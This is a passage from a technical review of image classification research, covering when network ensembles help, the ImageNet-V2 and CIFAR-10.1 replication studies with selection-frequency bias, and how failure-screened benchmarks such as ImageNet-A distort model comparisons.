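Classification error counts each answer as right or wrong, so the same disagreement can make a majority vote better or worse than the networks' average. If two of three networks name the correct class, their average error on that photograph is one third and the vote's error is zero. If two of the three name the same wrong class, their average error is two thirds and the vote's error is one. The networks split two to one each time, so a measure of diversity that ignores the correct label has the same value, and subtracting it from the average error cannot give the vote's error in both cases.

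### Separate runs and variants of one run

Training several networks separately takes a lot of computation. It takes less to make variants of one network by saving it at several points during training, switching off random parts of it, or slightly changing its weights after training. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared such variants with separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. At the same accuracy, predictions differed much more between separately trained networks than between a variant and its original network. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

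Fort and colleagues explain this by treating the training error as a landscape, where the height at each point is the error for one setting of the weights. Training moves a network downhill into a valley. Variants of one run stay near one valley and give similar answers, even if their weights have moved a long way, whereas separate runs end in different valleys. Fort and colleagues also built a path of low training error from one valley to another. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path while the predictions changed, so networks with similar accuracy can still fail on different pictures.

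Networks do not need very different starting weights to disagree. Summers and Dinneen got almost the full disagreement after changing one bit of one weight before training. The runs seem to need to separate early enough, which late variants of a finished run cannot do.

Even separate runs are much more alike than they could be. For two networks with accuracy a and C classes, Fort and colleagues calculate the disagreement rate that unrelated errors would give:

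2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if they erred independently and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes. Summers and Dinneen's networks, with about that accuracy on CIFAR-10, disagreed on only 10.7%.

### Disagreement relative to error

How much a vote gains depends on how large the disagreement is compared with the error. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define two quantities:

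improvement rate = (average error − vote error) / average error

disagreement-error ratio = average disagreement rate / average error

They prove that for C classes

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ [2(C − 1)/C] · ratio − (3C − 4)/C

The proof needs a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. For every t between 0 and ½, images with an error rate from t up to ½ must be at least as common as images with an error rate from ½ to 1 − t. Roughly, the images that a narrow majority gets wrong must not outnumber those that a narrow majority gets right. The first voting example satisfies this, but the version with an error probability of 0.6 does not, and voting increases the error there. When the condition holds, a vote is never worse than its average member. Theisen and colleagues found that it held in all the settings they checked.

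With 1,000 classes, the lower bound guarantees an improvement from voting only if the ratio of disagreement to error exceeds 1.5, and real ImageNet networks are far below that. In D'Amour and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50, the ratio is 16.0/24.1, or 0.66, on ImageNet and 50.9/74.1, or 0.69, on ObjectNet. Disagreement and error are both about three times as high on ObjectNet, so the theory gives no reason to expect a much larger relative gain from voting there.

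In experiments, the improvement rate followed the ratio more closely than these loose bounds require. It rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. The settings covered chemical and medical data as well as images. The slope differed between types of model, which the theory does not explain. Networks that fit their training data perfectly tended to have low ratios and gained little from voting. Random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, gained much more.

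In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) conjecture that when separately trained networks fit their training data perfectly, the share of images that most of them miss is less than 4/3 of the share that two of them both miss. This held for all but one of the ensembles of this kind that they tested. If it also holds for Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, where two runs both miss about 3.5% of the images, a vote among very many runs would miss at most about 4.7%, compared with 5.6% for one network. For his ImageNet runs, the same calculation gives a limit of 30%, which is no help because a single network's error is already lower.

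### One larger network instead

A fairer test of an ensemble is to compare it with a single network that is equally accurate. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. By this measure, an ensemble's error does equal the average error of its members minus their diversity. The ensemble and the single network both scored about 0.084 on the ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set.

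They then measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. Some correlation is inevitable, because both have more room to improve on images where the ResNet-18 does badly. But the improvements were as similar as those of two matched ensembles or two matched single networks, whose correlations are raised for the same reason. Combining several small networks therefore seems to fix largely the same errors as enlarging one.

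Fort and colleagues linked the robustness of ensembles to their diversity, but for photographs of the trained classes they tested this link only on images corrupted by software. Abe and colleagues also tested natural shifts, using 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They used ImageNet-V2 and CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes and pictures from ImageNet. On both sets, accuracy on the shifted images was closely related to accuracy on the ordinary test images, and the relationship was the same for ensembles and single networks. Ensembles did better on the shifted images than their members, but no better than expected for a single network with the same ordinary accuracy.

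Abe and colleagues also mixed architectures, forming ensembles of four randomly chosen networks with similar accuracy, and these too had no extra robustness. The result is weak evidence about ensembles that include models such as CLIP or ALIGN, because the 78 ImageNet networks were standard and differences in training data lower κ the most.

Theory offers a partial explanation. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study simple models that predict a number and have more adjustable weights than the training data require. They prove that an infinite ensemble of such models gives the same predictions as one infinitely large model, and that finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of weights. Photograph classifiers are more complicated, so this is only suggestive. *MobileCLIP* (2023)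 reports a similar result for real classifiers. Two medium-sized CLIP models together reached 80.1% on ImageNet, the same as one larger CLIP model with more weights than the pair. But four CLIP models together reached 81.7%, when none exceeded 80.1% alone, so an ensemble can still be the easiest way to outperform the best single network available.

### What a weaker network adds

A weaker network correctly classifies some photographs that a stronger one gets wrong. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) compared 466 random pairs of ImageNet networks from a public library. Even when the weaker network was up to 20 points less accurate, it was right and the stronger one wrong on about 2% of the validation photographs, or 1,000 pictures.

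If the student has 83% accuracy and the teacher 63%, and their errors are independent, the teacher would be right and the student wrong on nearly 11% of images. A share of 2% is much lower, and it means that the teacher also fails on about 88% of the images the student gets wrong.

Roth and colleagues take the 2% as evidence of "complementary knowledge", because a network that guessed at random would correct only about 0.1%. Random guessing is too weak a baseline, because even when two ResNet-18 runs differ only in their seed, each is right on about 6.4% of all the photographs while the other is wrong. The corrected photographs also cluster in a few related classes, especially when the teacher is weak, which is better evidence. But hard classes such as dog breeds could also produce clusters by chance, and only a comparison with retrained copies would show how much of the difference is real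 expertise.

Roth and colleagues next tried to transfer the teacher's knowledge to the student. The usual method, distillation, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. It improved the student in only 32.5% of cases, because the student often lost more knowledge than it gained. They therefore chose a model for the student to follow on each training photograph. If the teacher gave the correct class a higher probability than the original student did, the student followed the teacher. Otherwise, it followed a frozen copy of the original student. This method improved the student in 92.5% of cases.

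The gains were small. On the full ImageNet set, each of eight students improved by an average of 0.15 to 0.65 points. A teacher 4.8 points weaker than its student added 0.26 points, only about an eighth of the 2% of images on which a much weaker teacher could correct its student. Students improved most reliably in the classes where the teacher could correct the most errors, so the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

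The method also worked without labels, by following whichever model was more confident. This rule chose the teacher for 72% of the photographs that only the teacher classified correctly, and wrongly chose it for 9% of those that only the student classified correctly. The networks' outputs therefore partly indicate which one to believe.

### When some network is right

The oracle bound is the accuracy of an imaginary rule that picks a correct answer whenever any member gives one. For two networks with error rates e₁ and e₂, *SpecLook* (2026) writes it as

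1 − e₁e₂ − φσ₁σ₂

where φ is the correlation between their errors and σ = √(e(1 − e)) for each. The last two terms add up to the share of images that both networks miss. When the accuracies are equal, φ is the same as κ.

No real rule for combining networks can be expected to reach the oracle bound, which is the share of photographs that at least one network gets right. In the voting example, the bound for the three networks is 89.5%, but the vote is right on only 85.7% of the photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' ResNet-50 and ALIGN have a bound of 87.5%, and averaging them reached 83.4%. The bound for Mania and colleagues' 66 networks is 95.3%.

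Even random guessing can produce a high oracle bound. If 1,000 networks guessed at random among 1,000 classes, at least one would be right on 63% of the photographs, but no rule could pick out the correct guesses. Adding a member cannot lower the bound, but a poor member can make a vote worse. *Diversity Matters* (2026) found that voting suffered in this way when a weak multimodal language model joined a strong one, and that choosing the more confident answer worked better.

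Replacing a member with a more accurate one can lower the bound (the number of images that at least one member gets right) if the new member's errors fall on images that the other member also misses. *SpecLook* reports an example with questions about images. Changing the second model's input raised the number of questions it answered correctly by 204, but the number that at least one model answered correctly fell by 26, and the combined answer was correct on 33 fewer questions.

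Shared errors can limit the benefit of combining even unlike vision models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 multimodal language models from eight architectural families on three sets of questions about images. Because models within a family made similar errors, the 17 were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best single model was right. Taking a vote within each family and then a vote among the families raised accuracy on these questions by 18 to 26 points, but this overstates the method's benefit because the ordinary vote scores zero on them by definition. Across all questions, Bugaud's best method, a learned rule that considers how many families support an answer, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

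## Test sets collected a second time

Years of reusing the same test images may have inflated reported accuracies. To check, Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on the new images.

### Repeating the collection

CIFAR-10 is a hand-cleaned selection from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 search words. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their search words, then chose new pictures filed under the 25 most common words in each class, keeping the original proportions. The proportions matter because one class can contain very different objects. The most common word in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates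 following the original instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. The team then sampled about 2,000 images, leaving out near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, and ran no classifier until the set was complete.

The candidate photographs for the new ImageNet test set came from Flickr, the source of nearly all the original validation photographs. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 photographs for one class and ticked every photograph that contained the object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency, which measures how readily people accept the label. The grids also contained some of the original validation photographs, so the same workers supplied selection frequencies for old and new photographs.

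Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNet-V2 from one pool of candidate photographs and removed the mislabeled ones they noticed. Each version has ten photographs per class. The original validation photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version | Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same mix of selection frequencies as the validation photographs of that class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
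| Threshold0.7 | Random choice among those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The name ImageNet-V2 usually refers to the matched version, which is closest to the original.

### The drop and the ranking

Every classifier did worse on the new CIFAR-10 images and on the matched version of ImageNet-V2. The drop was 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The last column below divides the new error rate by the old one:

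| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet* | | | | |
| PNASNet, best network of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 times |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 times |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 1.5 times |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 times |
| Fisher vectors, an older method without a neural network | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 1.2 times |
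| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| PyramidNet, best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 times |
| Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because accuracy on 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of at most one point. The ranking hardly changed. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by more than four places, and on ImageNet ResNet-152 stayed 21st while PNASNet went from first to third. A straight line gives the new accuracy quite closely from the old one:

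ImageNet: new = 1.11 · old − 20.2 points

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 · old − 72.7 points

Fisher vectors lost about as much accuracy on the new photographs as ResNet-152, and AlexNet lost more than PNASNet. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test set as the cause of the drop. A classifier whose design was tuned to the old photographs would lose the points gained from that tuning when tested on new ones, while an untuned classifier would lose nothing. Later networks went through more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have made them lose more than early ones.

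The slopes of the two lines support the same conclusion. With a slope of 1.11, a network that gains one point of accuracy on the old photographs gains 1.11 on the new ones. Overfitting would push the slope below one, because part of each improvement would appear only on the old photographs.

Recht and colleagues accept that this argument does not rule out one form of overfitting. If any amount of tuning, however small, made every classifier lose the same number of points on the new photographs, the slope would not change. The slope also depends on measuring progress in points. Measured by the percentage fall in errors, progress from AlexNet to PNASNet was smaller on the new photographs (50%) than on the old ones (61%). Harder new photographs would produce that pattern without any overfitting. The slope rules out overfitting severe enough to account for years of apparent progress, but mild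 overfitting could still be mistaken for the effect of harder photographs.

Recht and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test images were near-duplicates of training images, and most classifiers got almost all of these right. Removing them would lower a classifier's accuracy from 93% to 92.4%, which explains only 0.6 points of a drop of about 8. Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at best. Adding half of the new images to its training data raised its accuracy on the other half by less than one point. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. So there was no obvious difference in style between the two sets, and the new one probably contains more of the kinds of image that classifiers already found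 hard.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Threshold0.7, one of the three versions of ImageNet-V2, has a higher average selection frequency than the original photographs (0.85 compared with 0.71), yet networks do 3.2 points worse on it. This is puzzling because networks should do better on photographs that workers accept more readily.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a likely reason. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would accept a label. Some doubtful photographs get a high estimate by luck, and choosing photographs by their estimates picks these up. If other workers judged the chosen photographs again, the average estimate would fall, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

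To see how this affects matching, suppose that workers accept a clear photograph 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. The original set is 80% clear because people had already filtered it, but the new pool is only 40% clear. If five workers judge each photograph, the probability that exactly four accept it is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328 for a clear photograph and 5 × 0.5⁵ = 0.156 for a doubtful one.

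Among the original photographs with four acceptances, the ratio of clear to doubtful ones is 0.8 × 0.328 to 0.2 × 0.156, so 89% are clear. In the new pool, the ratio is 0.4 × 0.328 to 0.6 × 0.156, so only 58% are clear. The new photographs are therefore worse on average than original ones with the same number of acceptances.

Doing the same for every possible number of acceptances gives the composition of the whole matched set. The last column assumes a network that is right on 85% of clear photographs and 45% of doubtful ones, which gives it 77.0% on the original set:

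| Workers per photograph | Clear photographs in the matched set | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 72% | 73.8% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 77.0% |

With five workers, the network loses 6.7 points even though it has not overfitted and the matching looked perfect. A fresh group of workers would reveal the problem by accepting the new photographs 75% of the time and the old ones 82%.

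Engstrom and colleagues derive a general formula for a simple case. Let s be the true selection frequency of a photograph, and let it follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β in the new pool, and α + 1 and β in the original set. If n workers judge each photograph, the matched set has the distribution

p_matched(s) = n/(n + α + β) · p_original(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_pool(s)

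The matched set is thus a mixture of the images the researchers wanted and images from the unfiltered pool. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, the pool's share of the mixture is 4/14, or 29%. More workers reduce this share, but no finite number removes it.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed all of ImageNet-V2 and part of the original validation set to 40 new workers per photograph. The workers accepted 85.2% of the original photographs and 80.7% of the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the original photographs and 73% for the new ones, so the order reversed, as regression to the mean predicts.

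Both numbers also rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more, admitted only workers with good records and put more previously accepted photographs in each grid. These changes should affect old and new photographs alike, but the team also looked for the bias in the original data, where conditions did not change. They matched photographs using five workers' answers and kept the remaining answers for checking. The matched photographs averaged 0.71 on the answers used for matching and 0.69 on the others. In another test, cutting the number of workers from ten to five widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

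### How much of the drop remains

The correction reweights the new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues estimated a network's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 photographs at each selection frequency, then averaged these accuracies in the proportions of the original set:

corrected accuracy = ∫ accuracy(s) · p_original(s) ds

Even 40 workers give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency, s, so plain reweighting has a weaker version of the same bias. Two methods address this. The jackknife estimates the remaining bias from how the answer changes when one worker's data are left out. The other method fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies, treating each estimate as the result of 40 random draws.

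| Method | Average drop left unexplained |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 workers' readings | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The correction also lowers the slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13, the same study's uncorrected estimate, to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected slope still shows no clear sign of diminishing returns, but it no longer suggests that better networks lose fewer points.

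These estimates assume, among other things, that the fitted curves describe the true selection frequencies well, although the result changed little when Engstrom and colleagues made the curves more or less flexible. The estimates also treat workers as interchangeable, but some tick more photographs than others regardless of what the photographs show. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this would explain more of the drop.

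Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. The workers who first labelled ImageNet accepted the original photographs, and later workers also judged them favourably, but only the later workers judged the new photographs. The original photographs could therefore be easier even at equal selection frequency, and correcting for this would require knowing more about the first round of labelling. Overfitting could also account for some of the remaining 3.6 points.

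The correction makes overfitting a less likely cause of the drop in accuracy, but even a perfect correction would not show why photographs with a low selection frequency are hard for networks to classify. Workers may hesitate to select a photograph because the object is small, the angle is odd, the breed of dog is hard to identify or the label is doubtful, and the correction does not distinguish difficult photographs from doubtful labels.

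### Trained people and photographs with several labels

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet and the newer ImageNet-V2 with every class that applied. The same five people then classified photographs from both sets into the 1,000 classes. They were equally accurate on both sets, while every network tested was less accurate on ImageNet-V2. On the 590 object classes, people beat the best network by 4 percentage points on ImageNet and by 10 or 11 on ImageNet-V2, depending on the version of the paper.

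This result may be compatible with that of Engstrom and colleagues, whose workers accepted the new photographs less often. Those workers glanced through grids of 48 without training, and a photograph that makes them hesitate may be easy for someone who has studied the classes. If so, many of the extra failures come from photographs that contain enough information for a correct answer, and the cause is in the networks or their training data. The evidence is limited because the test of human accuracy used only 1,000 photographs, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). With that sample, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between the sets could go undetected.

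Shankar and colleagues also allowed for photographs with more than one defensible answer. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes the scoring they recommend, which involves leaving out problematic photographs, counting an answer as right if annotators marked it correct or unclear, and averaging over classes. Ordinary top-1 accuracy is much stricter. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), networks had significantly lower top-1 accuracy on photographs with several objects, and for nearly a third of these, the official label was not the object people considered the main one. In those cases, networks that name the main object are all marked wrong only because of the label.

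Many photographs in ImageNet-V2 fit more than one label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports new labels for the whole set, with two labels for 23.85% of the photographs and more than two for 24.03%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to ImageNet-V2 having a higher share of these photographs than the original set, rather than to real failures.

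The smaller share of single-class photographs in ImageNet-V2 probably explains some of the drop in accuracy, but not most of it. The new labels leave about 52% of ImageNet-V2 photographs with a single class, while Kisel and colleagues' annotators found a single class in 58% of the original validation photographs they relabelled. If the two counts are comparable, the difference is 6 points. A network that got all the single-class photographs right and all the others wrong would lose 6 points of accuracy from this difference. Real networks would lose much less, because their accuracy differs far less between the two kinds of photograph. The effect could be larger if the two teams of annotators had different standards, or if the crowded photographs in ImageNet-V2 contain more objects than those in the original set.

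Shankar and colleagues' results point the same way, since networks still did worse on ImageNet-V2 when any valid label counted. If people were equally accurate on the object classes of both sets, the best network lost 6 or 7 points on those classes. PNASNet lost 10.7 points by ordinary scoring, so multiple labels may explain a few points of the drop. This comparison is rough because the networks and classes differ. The shares explained by selection frequency and by multiple labels cannot simply be added, since workers may well overlook the labelled object in a crowded picture, which would lower its selection frequency.

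### Whether networks fail on the same new photographs

An equal drop in accuracy does not show that networks fail on the same new photographs. Suppose two networks both have the accuracies assumed earlier, 85% on clear photographs and 45% on doubtful ones, but err independently within each kind. Both lose 6.7 points on the set matched with five workers, yet κ between them on that set is only 0.18, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 for networks on the original validation photographs. A common sensitivity to selection frequency could therefore produce the whole uniform drop even if most failures were not shared. Determining whether the failures are shared requires comparing the networks photograph by photograph.

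The new CIFAR-10 images provide some evidence that different classifiers fail on the same photographs. Recht and colleagues found images that all 34 classifiers missed, including the older methods. There are at most about 90 such images, since the best network missed only 4.5% of some 2,000, but if the classifiers' errors were independent, there would almost certainly be none. Recht and colleagues inspected these images and judged every label correct and every object recognisable. On this new set, called CIFAR-10.1, Abe and colleagues' ensemble and wider network also improved on largely the same images. Agreement between networks on CIFAR-10 is therefore not just a product of one much-used test set.

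Because Recht and colleagues had assembled the new images themselves, they also asked nine graduate students to classify the hardest 5% of each set, the images that the most classifiers missed. The students did not know which set an image came from. On average, they correctly classified 77% of the 500 old images and 78% of the 115 new ones. People can evidently recognise most of the images that many classifiers miss, so blur or darkness is unlikely to explain these failures generally. But with only 115 new images, a real difference of several points between the sets could have gone undetected if the students tended to misclassify the same images.

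## Images kept because a network failed on them, compared with adversarial perturbations

Recht and colleagues collected a test set for another purpose and then found that it included images every classifier missed. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for such images deliberately when they built ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs from the web, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and tested other networks on the rest. Their selection rule is a failure screen, meaning that it keeps an image only if one or more chosen models misclassify it.

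### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse. They left out classes that overlap, such as "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case", and classes that often appear in the background, such as "valley". The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where users label pictures of animals, and from Flickr and DuckDuckGo.

Two ResNet-50 networks screened the photographs. Both chose only among the 200 classes, and one had extra training on them. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. If either network got even one crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, the photograph was discarded. A second filter kept at most 15 photographs showing the same confusion, such as mistaking a lynx for a Persian cat. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear pictures that fitted only one class.

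The dragonfly images in ImageNet-A come from a pool of 81,413 iNaturalist photographs. The ResNet-50 screen left 8,925, the limit on confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80. The screen removed 89% of the photographs, so dragonflies on iNaturalist were not especially hard for a ResNet-50, and the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes mainly from the selection.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. This figure is high partly because the students had kept only clear pictures. It shows that people recognise some photographs that a ResNet-50 doesn't, but not how common such photographs are among a ResNet-50's failures. The students stopped at 80 dragonflies, although they could have selected hundreds more.

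### Networks that took no part in the selection

Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the following:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
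| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

AlexNet and DenseNet-121 did little better on these photographs than random guessing, which would give 0.5% accuracy. If the photographs were hard only for the two screening networks, these other networks would have done about as well as usual. The result is therefore strong evidence that networks with quite different architectures share failures. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that they could not assume this in advance, since in language tasks, examples chosen because BERT failed on them did not reliably make the weaker GPT-1 fail.

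The screening networks' own scores provide no such evidence, because the rule removed every photograph they classified correctly. The documentation of timm, a library of image models, says in *Validation and Benchmark Results* that "your typical ResNet-50 will score 0% top-1". That is true of a network that did the screening, but the newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%.

Guo (2026) shows in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that keeping images because a network failed on them can badly distort a ranking. He tested 103 public models on 600 randomly chosen ImageNet-A photographs, and the ResNet-50 used to select images for that dataset came last, below even AlexNet. CLIP ViT-L/14, a much stronger model, also came last on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images it had failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops.

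### Regression to the mean

A model that took no part in the screening may also do better than the screening model simply because the screening model was unlucky on some images. Take the earlier example in which every run gets 70% of the images right, every run misses 10%, and each run has an even chance of missing the other 20%. A failure screen keeps all the images that every run misses, but also some that the screening runs missed by chance:

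| Screening runs that must all fail | Share of images kept | Accuracy of the screening runs | Accuracy of a new run of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 0% | 2.9% |

With one screening run, a new run scores 25% although it is no better than the first. In general, if ε is the error rate of an image and k runs must all fail, the expected accuracy of a new run is

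1 − E[ε^(k+1)] / E[ε^k]

where E is the average over all images before screening. For k = 1, this is the share of one run's failures that another run gets right. For Jordan's ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, it is 22%. A benchmark screened with one network and one crop could therefore seem to show a gain of about 20 points for a model that is no better.

ImageNet-A largely avoids selecting photographs by luck, because two networks each had to misclassify a photograph on ten crops, with low confidence in the correct class. The newly trained ResNet-50 gives a direct estimate of the remaining effect, about two points, so luck in the screening explains little of DeiT-base's 28.2% accuracy.

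But a model no more accurate than the ResNet-50 can also score well on a set of ResNet-50 failures if it fails on different photographs, as ALIGN often does. A set of ALIGN's failures would likewise favour the ResNet-50.

ImageNet-Hard may be an example of the reverse case, since its images were screened with CLIP. On the half of the dataset that comes from ImageNet, Guo found that 22 image-text models scored on average 12.5 points below the score expected of supervised networks with the same ordinary accuracy. Correcting the labels reduced the gap to 8.4 points. Guo suggests that screening with CLIP may be one reason for the gap, but did not test this.

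### The rise in accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways to improve a ResNet-50's accuracy. The best alteration of the training images, pasting pieces of one photograph into another, raised it from 2.17% to 7.3%. Training on images with altered textures added only 0.13 percentage points. They had noticed that networks seemed to rely too heavily on colour, texture and backgrounds, for example by associating wood with nails or snow with shovels. The small gain from altered textures suggests that reliance on texture alone does not explain most of the failures.

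Training first on a large collection of scenes did not help either (1.56%). Even training on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%, so the failures do not seem to share one simple pattern that a network could learn to correct from about 6,000 examples. Training first on ImageNet-21k, which has roughly ten times as many labelled photographs, raised accuracy to 11.4%.

Changing the architecture helped more. Res2Net-50, which replaces the building blocks of a ResNet-50, reached 14.6%, and DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size, reached about 19%. DeiT-small was also trained on more strongly altered images, and one of those alterations had added about 4 points for the ResNet-50, so the architecture may not explain all of DeiT-small's gain.

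Image-text training brought a much larger jump. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and reported 77.1% accuracy for its best model, without any training on ImageNet labels. A ResNet-101 with the same accuracy on the ordinary validation photographs got 2.7%. Some of this gap must come from how the photographs were selected, because the screen used close relatives of the ResNet-101 and nothing like CLIP.

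*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for two newer image-text models, again without training on ImageNet labels:

| Model | Size | Picture width | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | 0.1 billion weights | 224 pixels | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| PE-core L | 0.3 billion weights | 336 pixels | 83.5% | 89.0% |

PE-core B is a transformer of about the same size as DeiT-base, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A is more than twice as high. Architecture and size therefore cannot explain the difference. It could come from PE-core B's 5.4 billion training examples, its use of text or other details of its training.

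Going from B to L, with the same amount of training data, adds 5 points on the ordinary photographs and nearly 27 on ImageNet-A. Higher resolution may be one reason, because extra pixels should help most when the object is small. Guo applied a version of the ImageNet-A screen to ordinary validation photographs. In the correctly labelled photographs that a ResNet-50 missed, the labelled object filled a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% in all photographs of these classes.

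In 2026, the best of Guo's 103 models correctly classified 91.5% of the 600 sampled ImageNet-A photographs, with a margin of error of about two points. This is close to the 90% estimated for the graduate students. A single person checked 200 of the photographs for Guo and judged 10% of the labels wrong, excluding those that could not be decided, so there may be little room left for improvement.

### Hard for all networks or for one generation

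Most of ImageNet-A was therefore hard for one generation of networks, mainly those trained on ImageNet labels alone. The photographs contained enough information for a correct answer, and later networks learned to use it. A shared failure by AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a network with very different training will fail on the same photograph.

Two things could make the progress look larger than it is. The photographs came from public websites, so the large web datasets used to train recent models may contain some of them. Developers have also had years to compare models on this one set and keep what works on it.

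The progress extends beyond ImageNet-A to ordinary photographs of easily distinguished classes, where persistent failures of this kind have almost disappeared. Guo applied the ten-crop rule to about 9,800 ordinary validation photographs in the same 200 classes, using a different network to screen them each time. AlexNet left 861 photographs, ResNet-50 left 223, and BEiTv2-L, a large recent transformer, left 58. Of these, about 740, 169 and 25 were correctly labelled.

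The rule allowed only 200 possible answers, which makes the task much easier. With all 1,000 classes allowed, ResNet-50 left 676 photographs unsolved and BEiTv2-L left 349. Many of the remaining failures are therefore confusions with the other 800 classes, a kind of error ImageNet-A was designed to avoid.

Newer models correctly classify many of the photographs that older networks missed, but they are still less accurate on them than on the average photograph. Guo also collected 444 validation photographs that at least 50 of 66 supervised networks missed, although two separate rounds of relabelling confirmed that each showed only the labelled class. He then tested 36 models that had not been used to select the photographs, all of them image-text models or models trained on much larger collections. Their accuracy on the 444 photographs averaged 44%, and the best model reached 70%. On the whole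 validation set, they averaged 79%.

### Perturbations that transfer between networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are usually too small for people to notice. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another. This effect, called transfer, occurred even when the second network had a different number of layers or had learned from a separate part of the training data.

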